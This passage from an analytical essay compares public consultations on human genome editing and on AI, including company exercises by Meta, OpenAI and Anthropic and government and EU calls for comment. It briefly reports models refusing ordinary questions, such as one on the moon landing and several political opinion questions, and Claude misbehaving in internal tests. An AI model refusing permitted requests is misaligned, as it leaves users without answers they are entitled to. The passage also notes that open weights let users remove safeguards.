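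The news broke in November 2018, just before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong. He Jiankui's university said that he had been on unpaid leave since February and had not told it about the work. In January 2019 provincial investigators reported that he had deliberately avoided supervision, and the university dismissed him. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

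The court found that the three had forged the ethics papers, sent other men to give blood in place of the HIV-positive fathers, and deceived the doctors who transferred the embryos. This is strong evidence for the account that blames a rogue scientist and his helpers, since no conference statement caused the forgery.

But several foreign scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. Michael Deem, his former supervisor at Rice, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some participants gave consent, though Deem's lawyers later denied that he had taken part in the study. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello disapproved and asked not to hear more, but remained a scientific adviser to He Jiankui's company until the news broke. Three Stanford faculty members had also discussed the plans with He Jiankui. The university cleared them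 of misconduct, noting that they had raised serious concerns with him and believed he was getting proper ethical approval.

These scientists had no obvious authority to report him to, and professional custom favoured keeping a colleague's unpublished work confidential. Baltimore spoke in Hong Kong of a failure of self-regulation, and *Traversing Uncharted Territory*, an Australian law article, repeats that explanation. The historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who interviewed He Jiankui at length, goes further, arguing that He Jiankui believed he was doing what the field expected of its pioneers, at a time when leading scientists had moved from asking whether anyone should edit embryos to asking how.

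Baylis's essay lends this some support. Many scientists accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus, but they meant different things by it. In a 2014 survey, 25 of 39 countries had banned heritable editing by law and four more in guidelines, which was close to political agreement against it. Scientists were divided. Society had not yet reached a consensus, so he could only have broken the rule to wait for one. Sheldon Krimsky, once a member of the Cambridge review board, was among those who cited the 2015 statement against him. By then the organisers of the Hong Kong summit had called his work irresponsible, but they had left the condition of societal consensus out of their statement. They asked instead for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway", meaning agreed steps from the laboratory to the clinic.

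The two accounts explain different failures. The people who carried out the deception were responsible for it, and a court punished them for it. The field's norms help explain why He Jiankui expected eventual acceptance and why nobody who knew spoke out publicly. Nobody outside China faced comparable consequences. The children bear the medical risk, and in 2022 two Chinese bioethicists were still urging the government to set up a centre to protect their health.

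### Two juries and a proposal

Researchers then began asking citizens directly. The Australian and British juries heard from experts and deliberated for about four days. Their organisers hoped the juries would lead to a global assembly.

| | Australia, June 2021 | Britain, September 2022 | Global assembly, proposed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 23 people with varied backgrounds and opinions | 21 people with a genetic condition in the family | At least 100, chosen by lot worldwide |
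| Question | Under what conditions might human genome editing be acceptable? | Are there any circumstances in which the government should consider allowing embryo editing for serious conditions? | Possibly, should there be global principles for regulating genome editing? |
| Result | Majority recommendations, with no heritable editing for now | 17 to 4 in favour | – |
| Addressee | Health officials and regulators | Policy makers in general | UN agencies, governments, companies and civil society |
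| Duty to reply | None, though officials responded on the last day | None | None |

The Australian government's medical research fund paid for the jury in Canberra, which considered both somatic and heritable editing. *Genome editing*, by Nicol, Rudge, Niemeyer and colleagues, describes most of its members as cautiously optimistic. They wanted more research and more public engagement before anyone considered heritable editing. *Genome Editing* (2021), a blog post that reproduces the interim report, adds that members wanted more time and more witnesses critical of the technology. They also recommended meaningful public participation in any process for approving heritable editing.

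According to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*, two jurors presented the findings to medical policy makers. One juror found it "enormously encouraging" that the officials had come. The University of Canberra, which helped to run the jury, says the gene technology regulator and the national medical research council received the report well. A good reception is a weaker response than a written answer to each recommendation, which nobody had promised.

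The British organisers chose people with direct experience of genetic disease. They recruited through patient groups and selected 24 people, partly at random, from 95 eligible applicants. Three of the 24, all Black British people with sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, were too ill to attend. The organisers had made a special effort to include them.

The vote of 17 to 4 simplifies the jurors' views, which they marked on a scale from 0 to 10. Thirteen chose 9 or 10, near the statement that the government should be debating a change in the law now. Four chose 8, which required strong guarantees. Of the four the organisers counted as opponents, two chose 6, "leaning towards YES, with conditions", and two chose 2, which meant perhaps in future but not now. Nobody chose 0, "in no circumstances, now or ever".

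The wording made it difficult to vote "no", because a juror had to believe that no circumstances could justify even considering a new law. The organisers also told the jury to assume that editing would one day be accurate every time, so that members could concentrate on ethics. It was sensible to separate ethics from accuracy, but the vote therefore cannot show what patients would accept at a real level of risk.

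The jurors attached fifteen recommendations, including free treatment through the National Health Service, no use of editing for enhancement, and legal protection for edited people against discrimination. Some feared that the debate itself would make life harder for disabled people. One juror, whose own condition counted as serious, asked, "does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?"

Wellcome Connecting Science, the education arm of a genome research campus near Cambridge, England, paid for the jury, led it and held it on the campus. One of the four oversight group members came from the research institute there, which has an interest in public acceptance of genomics. The witnesses did include a disability scholar who argued against embryo editing. In Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), academic observers judged the process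 fair overall, although some jurors from ethnic minorities felt sidelined. One observer and two of the jury's organisers had co-written the proposal for a global assembly, so the evaluation was not entirely independent.

The observers wrote that no decision-making body had commissioned the jury, so nobody expected such a body to respond directly. Some jurors hoped that Parliament would act on their report, but one expected people to twist it "to fulfil selfish aims". The jury's organisers had promised a briefing for policy makers. In *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), a student essay, a campaigner against the technology complained that the briefing had still not appeared. Newspapers reported the jury's vote just before the third international summit, in London in March 2023, where the summit's organisers again declared heritable editing unacceptable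 for the time being.

### The global assembly

Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues (2020) proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*. Its members would meet for a week or more, with interpreters, and hear from experts and advocates. Funding would come from bodies with no material stake in the technology. The assembly's report would have no standing in international law, but Dryzek and colleagues hoped it would influence the World Health Organization and other UN agencies, governments and companies.

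A group of 100 is very small for this purpose. In 2020 each member would have represented about 78 million people, and only about twenty countries had that many, so most nations would probably have had no member. Dryzek and colleagues wanted a range of outlooks rather than a delegate from each country, which is a good way to find neglected arguments but would be much weaker as evidence that the world had consented.

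In 2020 the University of Canberra's *DNA altering technology* reported that national events in four countries already had full funding. The global assembly was still only a proposal in November 2022, according to Participedia. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) has since concluded that random sampling may not be enough. He now recommends recruiting some people with a personal stake and giving extra places to minority outlooks. That would probably improve the discussion, but it would make the final vote even less useful as a measure of public opinion.

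### Who defines the question?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, had criticised this approach before the first summit met. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) she, Hurlbut and the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha argued that scientists were repeating the mistake of Asilomar by letting experts decide what is at stake, usually physical risk, before inviting the public to react. By then, they said, the experts have already assumed that the research is worth doing and that law and ethics must catch up with it. They wanted other people to help decide which problems deserved attention and whether editing was a good answer to them.

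The criticism applies to the 2015 statement. Society was to judge "the proposed application", so a scientist would make the proposal and everyone else would approve or reject it. Baylis and Darnovsky similarly argue that people should decide whether it is acceptable to alter future generations before discussing how to do it ethically. The Australian jury's question began with "under what conditions", which already leans towards asking how. The British question allowed people to reject editing in principle, but the public had no part in choosing the question.

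In 2018 Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a global observatory for gene editing, and they later founded it with Saha as the Global Observatory for Genome Editing. It collects views from different countries and traditions and brings people together to discuss questions that official reports leave out. In May 2025 it held its own international summit in Massachusetts, where participants discussed both the technology and what it means to be human.

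Dryzek and colleagues reply that monitoring and meetings of scholars do not by themselves bring in ordinary citizens. They accept that organisers can use public engagement to build support for an existing policy, but think good design lets participants challenge the framing. The British jury offers modest support for this. When the facilitators treated diversity and equity as a separate theme, some jurors objected, and the jury agreed that these concerns should be part of every recommendation.

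Delay also harms families who have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Some British jurors were sad to realise that any change in the law would come too late for them. Jasanoff and her colleagues can answer that patients should also help to set the agenda, and that patients might put better care first. It is harder to see how their approach would lead to a decision. An observatory can point out that experts have left out a question, but it has no authority to settle questions, and somebody still has to grant or refuse a clinic's application.

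### New companies and old prohibitions

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly develop somatic treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies damaged confidence in all gene editing. Their safety concerns may still be valid, but like the scientists of 1974, they had an interest in acting before others did.

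Some countries had already changed their rules. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo when the circumstances are serious. Prosecutors had no such law to use against He Jiankui, so they charged him with practising medicine illegally. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, although critics pointed out that a national statute appeared to forbid it. In Britain the fertility regulator recommended in 2023 making it easier for ministers to adapt the law to new techniques. The 2024 student essay reports that 80% of the members of the public who responded to the regulator's consultation disagreed. These respondents were self-selected, but less parliamentary scrutiny would make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible.

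The technique has since improved. In June 2026 The Irish Times reported that researchers had used base editing in human embryos, a step that may make it possible to engineer them. Preventive, a new San Francisco company, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup founded and run by Cathy Tie, aims to prove that the potential benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Such evidence could help meet the first condition set in 2015. Laboratory work cannot establish the second, that society agrees, and eleven years after the Washington summit no public body is responsible for deciding whether it does.

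## Consultations run by AI companies since 2022

Unlike the use of edited embryos, a chatbot's behaviour has an obvious decision maker, the company that builds and releases it (the developer). Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked members of the public for advice on how chatbots should behave.

In most of the earlier cases, a company or a group of scientists proposed a technology and a public authority consulted people about it. British Nuclear Fuels applied to build THORP, but it did not appoint the inspector or list the points he had to consider. An AI company that consults the public chooses the question, pays for the process, interprets the answers and decides whether to use them. The equivalent in the ammonia plant example would be the company recruiting the twenty residents itself and then deciding whether to open the plant. The AI companies ran these exercises voluntarily,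 though governments have since begun to place legal duties on developers.

### Meta's forums

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began with a pilot on climate misinformation. In 2022 it held a much larger forum on bullying and harassment in its virtual reality platform, with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024), a governance director at Meta, wrote that it was probably the largest deliberative exercise ever held.

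Meta then turned to AI. In October 2023, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. James Fishkin, who had defended the use of his method in South Korea, contributed to the full report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

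Participants discussed what principles should guide how chatbots talk to people and give advice. Opinion on some questions moved by as much as 20.5%, and by the end most participants thought a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers and could seem human, as long as people knew. Both answers suited Meta, which was building chatbots, though that does not make them insincere. The questions were about a chatbot's features, not about whether Meta should offer one.

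A year later Meta and Stanford held another forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Meta lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) says they discussed how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". This wording presupposes that agents should provide such experiences.

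Meta has been vague about what it does with the results. Broxmeyer wrote that its teams were reviewing the 2023 findings "as they can help plan for future work", but did not name any product changes. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real", but also said the company was still working out how to bring such input into its system.

### OpenAI: from grants to a ranking exercise

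OpenAI began by paying outside teams to test methods of public consultation. In May 2023 it announced a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, and it later chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 (OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024)). According to VentureBeat, many of the teams found that public opinion could change from day to day and that the right participants were hard to reach.

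One team came from the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team recruited about 1,000 people through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. Half of the international group worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. They voted online on short statements about priorities for governing AI, and at least 70% agreed on 307 of the 389 statements.

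Agreement was much rarer when the team asked whether a model should change its answers to fit local laws and culture. 144 people thought AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions, and 106 disagreed. In a group of young people, only two of 51 statements on cultural differences reached 70% agreement.

Devine and colleagues also admitted that their exercise led to no decision, whereas vTaiwan's consultations had usually fed into Taiwan's parliament. They told OpenAI that future deliberations would need a clear connection to power to mean anything.

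OpenAI then set up a team to collect public views and use them in its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the main result. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at five to 20 sample requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choice. An AI model also ranked the answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, which the participants did not read. The researchers then compared the two rankings.

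The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, guessing would have produced 50% agreement, which makes the result less impressive. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

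Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It explained that participants had judged single conversations, so they could not see risks that appear only across a whole platform, such as mass political manipulation. It also said that proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The public therefore had least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

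OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether these were the changes participants wanted. Still, it went further than Meta by saying that it had rejected some proposals and explaining why.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, trained a model on rules that came from the public. Anthropic already used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". Its employees had written the list for Claude, the company's main model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they replaced it:

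1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because others had sent in confused statements during a trial run.
2. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, and everyone had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
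3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, meaningless, off the subject or technically impossible. This left 275.
4. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored every statement by its support in both groups.
5. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
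6. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
7. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. For each request in the training data, an AI grader chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the training rewarded answers of the kind it preferred. Everything else about the two models was identical.

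The score in step 4 was the share of one group that agreed with a statement multiplied by the share of the other group. A statement needed about 0.723 to get in. One with the support of 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,

and would narrowly fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal article, warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, but the formula gives the smaller group a good deal of protection. In the raw data it contained about 35% of participants. If everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement and half of the smaller group did, about 82% of all participants would support it, yet it would score only 0.5. The protection covers only groups that the software detects, however. A minority scattered across both groups, such as disabled people, could still lose.

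The formula also removes whatever people disagree about. The statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights failed, and so did the statement that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggested that public participation might overcome partisan divisions. The experience of Devine and colleagues suggests a less hopeful explanation, that people agree on general principles but disagree about particular cases.

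About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. The two models compared as follows:

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
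| School mathematics test | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. They are on the Elo scale, which was invented for ranking chess players. A gap of 22 points means that one model should win about

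1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53%

of comparisons, so the difference in harm is barely noticeable. It is also unclear which model it favours, because the paper calls the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

The bias test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it is not given enough information to answer a question. Bias against disabled people fell more than most other kinds, which fits the new emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, calls the overall difference in bias "clear but small".

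When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, and the other refused to answer. But the model with the public constitution refused political opinion questions more often, which probably explains why its answers were less like Americans' own answers.

None of these tests measured whether the model followed the principles the public had chosen. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated how far a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic also thought that training both models on the same requests had probably been a mistake, since those requests were unrelated to some of the public's principles.

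The two models were for research and smaller than Anthropic's best ones. But one idea did reach a product, Claude 3, released in March 2024. In its model card, Anthropic credits this research for a new principle on disability rights.

### Interviews are not deliberation

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. Claude asked each participant a set list of questions and follow-ups, then sorted the answers into categories. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted help doing better work. The most common worry, at 27%, was that AI makes mistakes.

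These interviews with Claude were user research, not deliberation. In a deliberation, participants hear arguments from people who disagree with them and then form a view on a question that somebody has to decide. Interviewees talked to Claude one at a time, heard nothing from one another and had no proposal to consider. Meta's forums did meet this definition of deliberation. The Polis exercise fell in between because participants voted on one another's statements but could not discuss them, a limitation that Huang and colleagues listed among its weaknesses.

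Interviews with Claude users are a good way to learn how people use the product, but they exclude people who do not use Claude, so they cannot show what the public thinks about AI. Anthropic (2026) addressed this with a separate survey of 51,993 Americans, which the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts.

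### Who wrote the constitution of January 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 but did not use the 2023 method to write it. According to its acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on what kind of entity Claude is. All three worked at Anthropic. Dozens of colleagues commented, and several Claude models gave feedback and often supplied first drafts of passages.

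The acknowledgements also name 17 people outside the company who gave detailed comments. They include AI safety researchers, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a Catholic priest and a bishop. No sample of the public took part.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had given up lists of separate principles because it had come to believe that a model needs to understand the reasons behind its values to use good judgement in new situations. It did not explain why it had left the public out. Dropping the lists made the earlier method harder to repeat, because Polis produces short statements that people can accept or reject, and a thousand strangers cannot easily write a long argument together. They could still have commented on a draft or discussed its most disputed passages.

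Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though still by invitation. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports dialogues with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says these "might inform" the constitution. The *Washington Post*, quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development*, reported that about 15 Christian leaders attended a two-day meeting.

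In one conversation, scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though the researchers could not yet say whether the reminder or just the pause was responsible. The scholars had more visible influence on Claude than the 80,508 users did, probably because they discussed a particular problem with people who could act on it.

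### What the companies owed the participants

None of the three companies promised to follow the public's advice. They differed in what they said they would do and in how much they explained afterwards:

| | What the company undertook to do | What it published about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forums | Let the results inform its long-term approach | The results, but no list of what it accepted or refused |
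| OpenAI's grants | Pay for experiments with democratic methods | Lessons from the ten projects and plans for a new team |
| OpenAI's ranking exercise | Compare public views with the Model Spec | Accounts of changes it adopted or refused, with some reasons |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Use the results as rules to train a chatbot | The rules, the data, examples of rejected statements and its own judgement calls |
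| Anthropic's interviews | Use the answers for research | The findings and selected quotations |
| Advice on the 2026 constitution | Seek feedback | The names of commenters, but not what they advised |

OpenAI came closest to meeting the duty to respond that the OECD recommends for governments. Anthropic was the most open about its method in 2023. It kept its word to participants by training a chatbot on their rules, but it did not replace Claude's constitution with those rules.

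Nobody could penalise a company for ignoring the answers. The participants had no right to call a manager to a meeting, and no court or parliament was due to consider their conclusions. In Bovens's terms, each company gave an account only as far as it chose to. The same is true of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its own charter and says it owes the public "an honest accounting". A dissatisfied user can switch to a competitor, which costs the company money but does not oblige anyone to explain a decision.

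Companies have reasons not to promise more. In the blog post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. A company that had bound itself to the votes of 1,002 people in 2023 would have had trouble correcting the voters' mistakes. But it could remain free to change the rules and still commit to publishing its reasons for each change.

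### The question the companies did not ask

The companies asked how a chatbot should talk, what it should remember and which answers people preferred, but not whether to build a more dangerous model or what conditions would have to hold first. Anthropic's 2023 invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The moderators removed statements that a chatbot rule could not implement, such as one about keeping AI away from people with criminal records. They would probably also have removed a demand that the company stop building stronger models, because it cannot be written as "Choose the response that…".

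Participants in the agenda-setting stage of the project by Devine and colleagues could bring up the pace of development, but OpenAI had not tied any decision to that stage. In Anthropic's survey, which came closer, respondents chose up to three measures that would best ensure AI served humanity, and 27% included slowing its development for safety. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). But the question was about the industry in general, not about any model Anthropic planned to build.

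Mr Justice Parker at least considered whether Britain should reprocess nuclear fuel at all. Developers might answer that people know from experience how they want a chatbot to treat them, while a decision to stop building belongs to governments, and a company that stopped alone would leave the work to its rivals. These are serious arguments against letting a survey settle the matter, but weaker ones against asking the public, especially given the companies' stated reasons for consulting. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was uneasy about the "outsized role" developers play in choosing a model's values. OpenAI wrote that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The same unease should apply to deciding when a dangerous model should exist, which is a much greater power than choosing how a chatbot behaves.

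### Landemore's proposal

In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a public consultation on larger questions: what people want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. She would prefer citizens' assemblies around the world, but fears there may not be time. She argues that only the AI companies can reach enough people quickly, since ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million.

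Her plan has three tiers. In the first, AI models would question users around the world and, within months, draft a short global constitution for AI, showing where regions disagree. In the second, which would be slower, people would talk to one another online in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft. The third and slowest tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. These assemblies would report to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. The United Nations would be the natural body to convene it.

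Landemore accepts that the early draft would have limited legitimacy, because AI users may not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote the first democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. But many of those constitutions created elected legislatures that could extend the vote. A draft that AI models compiled from users' answers would create no such body unless the slower tiers followed.

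She also worries about the models. *The Economist* compared 25 of them with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that their answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and covered a narrower range of opinion. If one model wrote the draft, nobody outside the company could easily check how it had reached its conclusions. Landemore suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but a few companies would still control them all. The final constitution would have no legal force. She hopes it would gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because violating it would damage the reputations of governments and companies.

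Landemore directly addresses the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. She tells Anthropic that its own researchers have already proved that the first tier can work, and that the company lacks only the will to use it. That claim is too strong for the evidence, which consists of votes by 1,002 Americans on short statements and a week of interviews about how people use AI. Her complaint that OpenAI's 2023 grant programme never came close to what its reach could support is better supported, because she advised the company on the grants. She wants Meta to turn its forums into a permanent global institution.

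The companies could run the first tier alone, but the assemblies would need public money, official standing and governments willing to act on the results. Without these, the companies' own models would have written a draft that no authority had a duty to act on.

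## Government and international consultations on AI since 2023

Governments, unlike AI companies, can turn the public's views into law that binds every developer. Since 2023 many governments have asked for comments on AI, usually by publishing a document and setting a deadline for responses.

### Three calls for comment

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared calls for comment in Australia, the United States and Colombia, choosing these countries partly because all three governments had published responses. For each country, they asked how and when the government approached the public, what it gave people to read, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who replied, and whether there is evidence that it used the replies.

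| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation |
| Subject | Responsible AI in general | Powerful models that anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
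| Responses | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms and trade associations | 136 | 39 | 18 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| What followed | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, February 12, 2024 |

Australia received about 19 responses per million inhabitants, and the other two countries received between one and two. The consultations covered subjects too different for a fair comparison. Only the American one centred on frontier models. It concerned whether companies should be free to publish model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards.

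The NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Its head announced the call for comments at Washington think tanks, and the agency posted a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the respondents were insiders. This seems at odds with their own count, in which 74% were individuals, a third of them anonymous. But the anonymous respondents argued strongly for open models, so many of them probably already worked with such models.

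In Colombia, the ministry finished a draft two days before the consultation opened, gave people nine days to reply, and did not attach the draft to its announcement. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. More than half of the respondents were academics, although the ministry had already consulted academics and industry separately.

Australia made the most effort. Besides the written call, officials held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables for another 204. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on "Robodebt", a scheme in which the government unlawfully demanded welfare repayments using an automated system. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to take part.

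### What the three governments did with the answers

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. The same claim appears in the final document, but the document keeps the draft's structure and content and does not identify any changes that came from the public. People outside the ministry therefore cannot tell whether staff read the 73 forms and revised the roadmap in that time.

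The NTIA's head said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but did not say which. Its report advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Most of the anonymous commenters would have welcomed that advice, though Aaronson and Moreno found no evidence in the report that the comments had influenced it.

Australia's interim response summarised what people had said and matched their concerns to particular measures. It addressed points from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual, among others. The main measure was a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards, which operated until September 2024. The government also promised to explore setting up a permanent one.

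Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless give all three governments the same rating. They add "acknowledge" and "responsive" to the International Association for Public Participation's scale, and find that each government informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but was not responsive. By "responsive" they mean that a government changed its policy because of the comments. This seems harsh on Australia, since a government can answer people properly and still disagree with them. The Australian document came much closer to the duty to respond that the OECD recommends than anything Colombia or the United States produced.

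They mostly advise reaching more people through trusted public figures, regular online town halls and plainer background material. This would probably have raised the number of replies. But an OECD survey they cite found that only 32% of people in member countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and better advertising would not change that.

### The American AI Action Plan

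In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which the NTIA had consulted the public. He then ordered his advisers to write an action plan to sustain American dominance in AI. In February the White House science office asked the public what the plan should contain, and by the March 15 deadline it had received more than 10,000 comments, about thirty times as many as the NTIA had received. The large AI companies and trade associations sent detailed proposals. Many of the individuals who commented were writers and artists who objected to companies training models on their work without permission.

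White House officials wrote the plan and published it in July 2025. It recommended more than 90 federal actions, including removing regulations that slow AI development and encouraging open models. It did not indicate which recommendations came from the comments, and it left out copyright. In a speech at the launch, Trump said that a successful AI programme could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model had learned from. This partly addressed the copyright issue, but it was not a direct reply to the people who had submitted comments.

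The officials had broken no rule, because both the NTIA and the White House science office had issued requests for information, which do not oblige an agency to respond to comments. When an American agency makes a binding regulation, it must publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency does not. The difference matters a good deal for frontier AI, because the United States has made most of its federal AI policy through orders, plans and voluntary agreements.

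### Writing the European code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The Act states these duties in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it is obeying the law.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces this part of the Act, organised the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people took part, from AI companies, smaller firms that build on their models, universities and campaign groups. The office also received about 430 written submissions. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. One was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has often warned of catastrophic risks from AI. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took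 comments on each, so participants could follow what had changed.

The companies covered by the code also had their own workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave them privileged access. The chairs had a practical reason for the workshops, since the companies knew best how they tested their models and could refuse to sign. The final code came out in July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

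This consultation had the clearest connection of any on AI to a decision about frontier models. Nobody had to give each participant an explanation, but the Commission had to judge whether the code was adequate and could answer for that judgement in the European Parliament. However, nearly all the participants were professionals, and members of the public could take part only if they belonged to a participating organisation.

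### Panels of ordinary people

In 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers, its government convened 60 residents, chosen by lot, for three weekends between February and April. They heard from experts and drew up their own messages on what the EU should do about AI.

The panel met too late to change the AI Act. EU negotiators had agreed on the text the previous December, and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the panel was still meeting. The members could influence only how the EU applied the law and what it did next. Belgium forwarded their report, but no EU institution had commissioned it or was obliged to reply.

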